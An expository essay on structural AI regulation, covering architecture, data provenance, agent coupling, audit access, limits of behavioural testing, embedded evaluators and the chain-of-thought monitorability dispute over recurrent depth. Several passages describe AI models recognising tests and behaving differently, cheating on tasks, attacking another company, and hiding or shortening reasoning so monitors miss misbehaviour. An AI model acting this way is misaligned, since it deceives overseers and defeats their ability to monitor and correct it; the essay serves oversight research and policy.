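# Regulating how AI systems are built, trained and connected, not only what they do

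## What a rule on AI can apply to

A rule on artificial intelligence (AI) can apply to what a system does or to how its makers put it together. A behavioural rule covers the system's outputs and actions, and regulators usually check compliance by testing the system. A structural rule covers its design, training data or connections to other software. For example, a law that forbids a bank to refuse loans on grounds of race is behavioural, while one that requires the bank to record where its credit model's training data came from is structural. Most AI rules and safety tests today are behavioural. Anyone drafting a structural rule first has to know what the parts of an AI system are and who chooses them.

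### Models, agents and workflows

The core of a current AI system is a model, and nearly all leading models are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of small computing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, over an immense number of examples. This makes regulation harder, because an inspector who examines a trained credit model will find only numbers, and no line of code that contains the lending policy. But people do choose the arrangement of the layers and the training examples, and a regulator can hold them to those choices. The arrangement of the layers is part of the architecture, a term that also covers the design of the memory, tools and other software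 around the model.

Developers train AI models in stages. They first collect text, images or other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and format the rest. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training adapts the base model to its intended use. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as past loan files, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some of the examples used in post-training come from other models. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model and acquires some of its ability, and presumably some of its faults.

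*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that how developers curate pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do. Training data provenance is the documented origin of the data and a record of everything done to it before training.

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers make a product by adding other software. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the system around it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists an agent's parts as a model, written instructions, a memory, some ability to plan, tools, and protocols for communicating with tools and other agents. An agent usually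 also has controls, such as a requirement for human approval, and a log of its actions.

Suppose a bank handles loan applications with several agents. An intake agent reads payslips and tax returns and writes a summary. A scoring agent estimates the risk of default from the summary and a credit file. A fraud agent looks for signs of forgery, and a decision agent uses both reports to approve the loan, refuse it or pass the case to a loan officer. IMDA calls this pattern sequential, because one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. The bank could instead have a supervisor agent call the others as tools, or let the agents work at the same time and hand cases to one another, which is called a swarm. IMDA reports a comparable arrangement at Bank of Singapore, where agents extract figures from clients' tax and property documents, draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth and check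 the draft, and staff make the final decision.

The bank's agents affect one another through coupling, which is any link through which the state, error or action of one component affects another. Some coupling is easy to draw on a diagram, such as every later agent's reliance on the intake summary. If the intake agent misreads a salary, the mistake passes to the agents after it. Other coupling doesn't appear on the diagram, because two agents can be linked without exchanging messages. The scoring and fraud agents, for example, may run on the same underlying model. A defect in that model would then affect both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

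For this reason, three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) treat the whole set of coupled components as the thing to govern in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They use a lending calculation to show that every component can pass its own check while the whole breaks the requirement set for it, which they call non-compositionality. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) likewise argues that a pipeline of validated modules can fail in a way that no audit of a single module would reveal.

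### Working back from the harm

Tracing a harm back through its causes helps to identify what a rule could apply to. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, who worked at Apollo Research, which audits advanced AI systems, did this for AI in general in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (November 2023). They were thinking of catastrophes, but the causal chain they describe also fits a wrongly refused loan.

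The most direct cause of the refusal is the system's behaviour, meaning the outputs it produced and the context in which it produced them. Behaviour depends on the system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for acting on the world. A decision agent can refuse an applicant if it has write access to the loan ledger, but otherwise it can only recommend a refusal. Affordances grow when a developer adds a tool, opens an internet connection or releases the product to more people, so the risk can rise without any change to the model itself. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want an audit of every proposal to extend a system's affordances.

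A rule can also apply to a system's capabilities, meaning what it could do, or its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The framework divides capabilities by access. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any possible tools and access. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the access it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its current access to get more. For example, a model that cannot add long numbers can still get the sum right if it has a browser and finds a calculator. Reachable capabilities are the main concern for the bank, because an agent with no payment rights could still make payments by sending instructions to an agent that has them.

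An AI system's capabilities depend on the algorithms it implements, which the framework calls its mechanistic structure. The system's architecture and weights determine these algorithms, as do its prompts and any database it searches. Learning produces this structure, and it depends on the content of the training data and on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its use. Removing a dangerous subject from the training data makes the matching ability harder to acquire, but the model may still use what it knows about similar, safe compounds to work out how to synthesize a hazardous one.

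The rest of the chain consists mostly of human decisions about how to design the training run (the "training experiment"), how to deploy and secure the system, and which institutions and incentives surround these activities. Sharkey and colleagues match the chain with five kinds of audit, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes what auditors would do at each step. The table shows the steps, the audits and the three objects of structural rules side by side.

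| Step, from the effect backwards | Where architecture, provenance and coupling sit | Kind of audit |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None of them; behavioural rules apply here | AI system evaluation |
| Affordances | Coupling: tools, links to other agents, spread of the system; also the software part of architecture | Deployment audit (intended access), security audit (unintended access), training design audit (access during training) |
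| Capabilities and propensities | None of them directly | AI system evaluation |
| Mechanistic structure | Architecture; coupling through a shared database | AI system evaluation |
| Learning | None of them directly | AI system evaluation |
| Effective compute and training data content | Provenance | Training design audit |
| Security | Coupling that nobody planned | Security audit |
| Deployment design | Coupling, when the developer chooses it | Deployment audit |
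| Training-experiment design | Architecture and provenance, when the developer chooses them | Training design audit |
| Governance and institutions | The firm's procedures for all three | Governance audit |

A developer chooses a system's architecture before training, and it persists in the finished system. An auditor can therefore still examine it after training, but by then the developer has spent the money and will resist a change. The auditor also needs the right access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* distinguishes black-box tests, in which auditors compare inputs with outputs, from white-box techniques, in which they look inside the model. Black-box tests do not examine mechanistic structure.

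Provenance fits the chain less well. The framework has a step for the content of the data, but an auditor could review that content, find nothing dangerous, and still not know that another company's model wrote half of it. Coupling is even harder to place, because the chain covers only one system and the tools and agents connected to it. It doesn't cover two systems that share a supplier but never interact. An auditor at the bank would have to draw one chain for each agent and then compare them.

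### Performance, design and management standards

The chain gives a drafter places to intervene. Regulators of factories and food plants have more experience than regulators of AI in deciding how to intervene. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in.

A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means open. A limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical is one: the factory may ventilate, seal off the process or change the chemical. A design standard prescribes the construction or the method, as when environmental rules make a plant install a particular pollution-control technology. (Coglianese and Lazer use the term "technology-based" for this form.)

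A management-based standard requires the firm to plan and to document. American meat and poultry plants work under one called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Each plant has to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, find the points where it can control them, set its own limit for each point and write down what it will do when it exceeds a limit. Government inspectors do not approve the plan beforehand, but they may read it and all the records, and take their own samples.

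Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best form of rule depends on whether the government can measure the result at a bearable cost and on whether the regulated firms are alike and change slowly. Performance standards work well when results are measurable. A design standard is workable when firms are alike and their technology is stable, because one good design suits nearly all of them. If neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strongest, provided the regulator can get firms to take the planning seriously.

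Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put AI in that last position. They argue that a fixed rule will tend to miss its target because models differ internally, the same model has countless uses, and everything changes fast. Under a ban on racial variables, for example, a model may still learn to discriminate using postcodes, and the ban may keep developers from detecting the problem.

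This argument is convincing against a single design standard for all AI, but weaker against a narrow one. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept performance tests for tools with one well-defined job, such as AI-assisted brakes. A similar allowance seems reasonable for a design rule that covers only agents deciding on consumer loans, because the banks using them do much the same thing, even if their technology keeps changing.

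In these terms, a behavioural rule is a performance standard. A structural rule is a design standard if it specifies how a system must be built, and a management-based standard if it leaves that to the firm but requires a plan and records. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would apply rules on the most advanced AI to companies with certain characteristics, such as high annual spending on AI research, instead of to models or uses with certain characteristics. This determines who has to comply, and the duties themselves could still be structural.

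### From disclosure to prohibition

Structural rules vary in how much they restrict the developer. A duty to disclose is among the mildest. The bank would have to tell its regulator, or its applicants, which model runs each agent and who supplied it, but could otherwise build as it liked. Coglianese and Lazer note that some disclosure rules are meant to inform the public, while others are meant to change how managers act by making them collect the facts. The purpose is worth settling before drafting, because a confidential report to the regulator may be enough to change managers' conduct but would not inform the public.

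A duty to keep records for inspection requires more work and gives the regulator more information. The bank would log every change to the connections among its agents, keep the history of its data sets, and hand both over on request. HACCP includes such a duty. Its effect depends on how the records are used. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required firms with large quantities of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less. The law did not require firms to carry out the plans, and it kept the plans from the public.

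A condition allows a developer to build or run the system only if it has a given property. Coglianese and Crum point out that Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets a mandatory standard for the "statistical properties" of the data that developers of certain AI tools may train on. A US settlement with RealPage, a maker of rent-setting software, restricts the data its software may use. For the bank, a condition might say that the scoring agent and the fraud agent must not run on the same underlying model. To set a condition, the regulator has to know enough to pick the right property, and the objection about fast-changing technology is strongest here.

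The strongest rule is a ban on building something at all. The bans that Coglianese and Crum cite mostly concern uses or whole products. Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices, and Italy's data protection regulators at first prohibited ChatGPT outright. A structural ban would instead prohibit a particular design, such as a decision agent that retrains itself on its own past refusals.

The drafter also has to decide when someone will check compliance. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) separates the stage that a rule targets from the stage at which a regulator checks compliance. Either can fall before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment. A rule on which data a bank may use targets the stage before training, but an examiner may only check compliance years later, after a complaint. By then the bank may have deleted the data set, and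 the case will depend on whether anyone had to keep a record of it.

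## When testing behaviour is not enough

A regulator can usually demand a test of behaviour more easily than a change of design, so a drafter should first work out what a test could show. Suppose the bank runs its decision agent on 10,000 independent trial applications and finds no wrongful refusals. The agent's true failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes every trial is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 37% at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and it falls to 5% at a rate of about 3 in 10,000, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. After n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

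Whether 3 in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how often people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. A bank with 50,000 applications a year would expect at most about 15 wrongful refusals. But if many lenders used the same agent a total of 100 million times, the clean test could not rule out 30,000 wrongful refusals. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about three million clean trials. The rate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. In the paper's experiments, with 9,000 outputs per model, Google's Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of cases but almost never wrote gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote gibberish in 6.1%.

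In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no failures should change the view of a regulator who is unsure whether a system carries a given risk or only half that risk. Suppose the regulator starts at even odds and the riskier version fails 1 time in 1,000. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, should lower the probability of the riskier version only from 50% to about 44%. If the riskier version fails 1 time in 100, 458 clean prompts are enough to cut its odds tenfold. Tests therefore work well for common harms. Below a failure rate of about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts could not halve the odds, and Kaur recommends that regulators rely on other evidence. Nobody has good figures for how often models give real help with, say, a chemical weapon, so it is uncertain which harms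 are that rare.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's example, an attack would break an unsafe system nine times in ten and a safe one once in ten. If one such attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. These rates are invented, and a real tester would have to establish them. Even so, requiring better tests may be all that a regulator needs to do, and a drafter should consider this before any rule on design.

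### When the test differs from real use

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble the cases the system will meet. Suppose 1 applicant in 100 has income from abroad, the trial files include no such applicants, and the bank's agents wrongly refuse a tenth of them. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, more than three times the calculated upper bound. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated bound but not the real failure rate. The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent, so it doesn't apply to 10,000 rewordings of a hundred files.

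*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) and finds that a model's score depends on how the tester runs the test. The benchmarks measured concrete harms reasonably well but did much worse on harms that depend on norms or context. Unfair treatment of a loan applicant is probably the second kind of harm.

A different problem arises when a model can tell a test from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews the evidence. Leading models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Models that write that a prompt looks like a test tend to refuse more often and get better safety scores. In other experiments, when researchers changed a model's internal representation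 of being in a test, its compliance with harmful requests changed too, which suggests that the link is not a coincidence.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from real conversations in all six models studied, whose weights anyone can download. At the best layer, it scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs gave no sign that the model had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs did. An overseer who only reads the text would therefore miss most of this signal. However, test questions differ from ordinary chat in style as well as purpose, which may explain part of the separation, and a model may represent the difference without acting on it.

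Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. The model had remarked on being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. If a model does behave differently in tests, the bound of 3 in 10,000 describes only its behaviour in tests, and running more tests does not show how it behaves outside them.

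### How oversight may weaken

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The study examines whether people will still be able to audit and monitor AI systems and investigate incidents as the technology changes. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities. It concludes that oversight today relies on features that current systems happen to have, and that these are likely to erode unless somebody acts to preserve them.

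One such feature is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Overseers can read it, and often learn more from it than from the answer. Current systems also store their memories and exchange messages in ordinary text, but a developer could change either in the next design. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the study, reports more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. Some of this pressure is already visible, as the most advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Companies do not routinely track many of the features that oversight needs, so some oversight could be lost without anyone noticing.

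This is expert judgement, and the interviewees were not a random sample of the field. Taylor, the study's lead author, explains in an accompanying post that "likely" in its ratings of individual risks means a 55–75% chance over the period before AI fully automates AI research. He personally thinks that, at present, people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, for example by reading its chain of thought.

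The experts disagreed on several matters that affect how much a regulator should intervene in design. Some expect developers to move to models that reason in internal states instead of text, possibly through recurrent depth (running the same layers several times before each piece of text). Others doubt this. The experts also disagreed about whether watching what a system does and blocking suspicious actions will be enough. If it is, a regulator could leave the model's design alone and regulate what the system has permission to do. They disputed how much can be learned about real use from honeypots, which are staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Experts who think little can be learned have less reason to accept a clean test as proof of safety. Finally, the experts disagreed about whether a model trained to be honest will stay honest outside training.

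In one structural recommendation, the study advises developers to keep text-based reasoning and memory where possible, and to keep logs that let others reproduce worrying behaviour. UK AISI notes that not all the interviewees necessarily endorse this advice.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor's access to the system determines which of these problems they can find. Casper and colleagues from MIT, Apollo Research and other institutions sort access into levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

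| Access | What the auditor gets | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries: the auditor chooses inputs and reads outputs | Failures that the auditor manages to trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each output | More failures, with better-aimed tests |
| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Dormant abilities, worst-case behaviour and the location of a fault |
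| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the company's own test results | Faults in the data or method, and the decisions behind them |

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries are not enough. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. Queries also cannot separate the parts of a system. If the bank's decision agent gives a polite, lawful answer, an auditor cannot tell whether the model produced it or a filter removed something worse. A developer who knows the test may correct the outputs on the test cases and leave the underlying fault in place. Models' explanations of their decisions do not help much either, because they often differ from the real reasons.

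Auditors with internal access can gather a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues discuss a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the chatbot can only collect examples in which it did not. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could check whether the user's politics can be detected in that activity at all. If not, the model can hardly be adjusting to them. The same check for an applicant's ethnicity would be useful at the bank. Documents and data reveal other faults. Researchers who examined widely used training sets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

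There is a reasonable case for auditing AI systems by querying them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system people will use, works whatever the design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. However, UK AISI's study judges that while the simplest white-box methods are entering practical use, the more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical work.

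Companies also worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tools on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on its premises as international nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors sign would add legal protection.

### Assessors inside the companies

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading private models could mostly only query them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has since obtained more access, and two of its 2026 assessments show the difference. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, mainly through queries. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. In May, METR (2026) had used non-public material to review an Anthropic report on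 the risk of AI automating research. It found that a staff survey in the report was weak evidence and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which querying the model could not have revealed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model, so testing remained useful even with access to the documents.

Auditors then began asking to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the model was final, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

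On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. This is a clear change from the terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which allowed the company to block publication altogether, although it made no redactions.

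The deeper access has produced a finding that differs from the company's own. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

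OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to a handful of models. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

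In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

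All of this access is voluntary, and that affects what evaluators publish. Early in 2026 METR examined the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that each company could withdraw silently, and that METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A regulator with a legal right of access would have less need to protect the relationship. The embedded assessors are also placed with developers, so they will not see how a bank connects the models it buys. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

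### Objections to structural rules

The oldest objection to structural rules follows from Coglianese and Lazer's case for performance standards, which leave firms free to find better designs. If a regulator forbids the bank to run its scoring and fraud agents on the same model, the bank may have to use a worse model for one of them, even though a second check by a loan officer would have reduced the risk more. This is a good reason not to have structural rules for harms that tests can measure, but it is a much weaker one for harms that are too rare to measure or that appear only when nobody is testing.

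Coglianese and Crum object that design rules go out of date. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give this some support in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They judge that assurance about a model goes out of date fastest, because attacks and architectures keep changing, while assurance about a firm's governance lasts longest. A drafter can reduce the problem by requiring a property instead of a technique, for example that an overseer can follow the system's reasoning, whatever kind of network it uses. Giving the rule an expiry date would also help. Even with both measures, the regulator may still choose the wrong property and hold back a safer design until someone amends the rule.

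Others would regulate only the use of AI, not its development. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the American and Chinese governments both expect to manage risks downstream instead of constraining development in advance. There are good arguments for this approach. The harm to a loan applicant occurs in use, laws against discriminatory lending already cover it, and the same model may be harmless in a tool that drafts emails. But the approach depends on the user being able to find and correct the defect, and the bank cannot inspect training data that its supplier keeps secret. Rules on use may also come too late, as in the Hugging Face incident.

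Regulators could also set rules for the firm as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment proposal would do this for companies that spend heavily on AI research, and METR designed its early-2026 assessment around companies instead of individual models. A firm-level rule stays useful when a firm replaces its models, and it can cover how managers respond to warnings, which no test of a model would reveal. It is largely compatible with structural rules, because a firm's duties could include keeping records of training data. Gomez and colleagues themselves regard audits of models as the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, and find that a combination of levels is the most resilient. A firm-level rule is weakest where the harm crosses company boundaries, as when two banks rely on the same faulty supplier.

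### Deciding whether to write one

Despite these arguments, a structural rule is worth considering if any one of three conditions holds: tests cannot reveal the harm, the defect is cheaper to fix upstream, or no single component causes the harm.

To find out whether tests can reveal the harm, a drafter can divide the tolerable number of failures by the expected number of uses, then divide 3 by the result to get the number of trials needed without a failure. If the bank could tolerate 5 wrongful refusals in 50,000 applications, it would need 30,000 such trials, which is laborious but possible. A tolerance of 10 failures in 100 million uses would require 30 million. The drafter should then ask whether the trials cover the people the system will serve, and whether any evidence shows that the model behaves differently in tests. If better tests would solve the problem, the regulator should require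 them. Otherwise, a rule that gives auditors access to internals and documents is an obvious candidate.

The cost of a repair depends on who makes it and when. If a supplier's training data contains thousands of mislabelled loan files, the supplier can correct them once, while twenty banks would each have to find the fault and work around it. The same is true of data poisoning, where someone plants harmful examples in the data. Casper and colleagues add that training a finished model on the cases it got wrong may leave the underlying problem in place. But the supplier's repair is cheap mainly before training. If the fault is found later and a simple check at the bank catches it, a behavioural rule for the bank may cost less than retraining the model.

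When harm arises from a combination of components, the drafter can ask whether any one supplier or operator could remove it by correcting its own part. If so, that supplier or operator should bear the duty. If not, the harm may be a case of non-compositionality. If a single bank runs all the agents, it can test them together, and a behavioural rule on the combined result may be enough. When the agents belong to different firms, often nobody can run that test, and the regulator has to consider how the agents are connected.

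The drafter must also be able to name the structural property that causes the harm and someone who can check for it. Where the cause is still uncertain, a duty to keep records or disclose the design is a better start than a condition or a ban. Such a duty burdens firms less if the drafter is wrong about the cause, and it gives the regulator evidence for a more precise rule later.

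## Setting rules on model architecture

The most disputed property of model architecture is how much reasoning a model can do before it has to write any of it down. The dispute became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after a press report about its design.

### Why a model has to write its reasoning down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, it passes the text so far through its layers. Each layer works on the results of the layers before it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can take in one pass. The model then adds the new token to the input and starts again at the first layer. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares this to writing down your working in a hard maths problem.

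Suppose the bank's decision agent runs on a model with 80 layers, and each step of an assessment takes ten of them. The model can take eight steps per pass, so an assessment of 40 steps, each depending on the one before, would need five passes, and the model would have to write down at least four intermediate results. Real models don't divide their work so neatly, but they face this kind of limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information can get from the later layers back to the earlier ones only through the written text. A model therefore has to write something down during any long enough chain of reasoning.

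That text, the chain of thought, is useful evidence partly because developers mostly reward the final answer and leave the reasoning ungraded, so training does not directly push the reasoning to look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues report that models about to cheat on a task have often written that they were going to. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, points out that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

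A model can write out its plan because the task is too long to complete without writing, or merely because it tends to write out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider the tendency less dependable, since it may fade with further training. The need to write lasts as long as the architecture imposes it, and a rule on architecture could protect it. Even then, people might not be able to understand the text. A model could in principle use words with private meanings, though its training on human writing makes it use most words as people do.

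### How recurrent depth changes the limit

A developer can raise the limit without adding layers by using recurrent depth, also called looping, which runs one block of layers repeatedly for each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Its operator can choose the number of repetitions when the model is in use.

Suppose a model has 20 layers, then a 40-layer block that it runs three times, then 20 more layers. It stores 20 + 40 + 20 = 80 layers, but each token passes through 20 + (3 × 40) + 20 = 160 layers in sequence. In the loan example, this model could take 16 steps per pass, so it would need three passes instead of five and would have to write down only two intermediate results.

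The looped model has about as many parameters (essentially its weights) as an ordinary 80-layer model, so a parameter threshold would not detect the looping. A threshold on training compute would partly reflect it, because every repetition uses computation, but could not distinguish extra repetitions from extra training data. The operator can also change the number of repetitions later. If the block ran six times, the same 80 stored layers would give 280 in sequence. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the loop count as something a company could easily increase under competitive pressure.

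The same post argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. If that is right, the drafter should worry about sequential depth, however the developer achieves it. Looping still deserves some attention of its own, because it makes great depth easier to reach. So far, researchers have not found that more loops are always better. Geiping and colleagues averaged 32 loops when training a model with 3.5 billion parameters, while the largest looped model in the post's literature survey, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same holds for much larger models.

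### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, cited an anonymous source who said that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

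Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here is the length of the longest chain of calculations in which each depends on the last. GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one pass, so Hashim infers that a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes The Information's account and says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

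Some critics thought that a company should never give up any readable reasoning for performance. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might adopt the technique and take it further.

Others doubted that the depth figure measures the right thing. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, another LessWrong post, describes a test of step-by-step problems that models had to solve without writing anything. Astra solved problems roughly four times as long as its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. The author later found that Astra was taking statistical shortcuts on some of the problems, so these ratios may overstate its reasoning. But the earlier post on Astra's architecture cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of problem a model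 could solve this way. At that rate, a model with twice the depth could solve problems about six times as long. The estimate is shaky, and loops probably add less than new layers do. Still, "a factor of two" in depth could greatly increase what a model can work out without leaving a record.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on 3 September, contains much more evidence. OpenAI's researchers tested how well a second AI model could detect what Astra was doing from its chain of thought, its actions and outputs, or the full record. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its chain of thought or the full record, but easier to monitor from its actions. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. When it wrote more, most of the difference from Sol disappeared.

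Two other results help to explain the decline. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning text, such as using only lower-case letters. In texts of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this much control over the text could also make it less informative. UK AISI tested models on competition maths with no written working. The hardest problems that Astra could solve half the time would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although UK AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

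OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is encouraging, but some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

It remains unclear how much the architecture contributed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, but this does not rule out an effect on how much Astra can do without writing its reasoning down. Outsiders cannot check for either effect because the system card does not describe the architecture. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper and by then at OpenAI, attributed the lower monitorability to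 greater intelligence. Sify reports that the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka also considers the link to looping weaker than the headlines suggested.

### Other reasons why monitoring is getting harder

Three days after the release, Pachocki acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them more capable before they write anything. He did not list recurrent depth as a reason.

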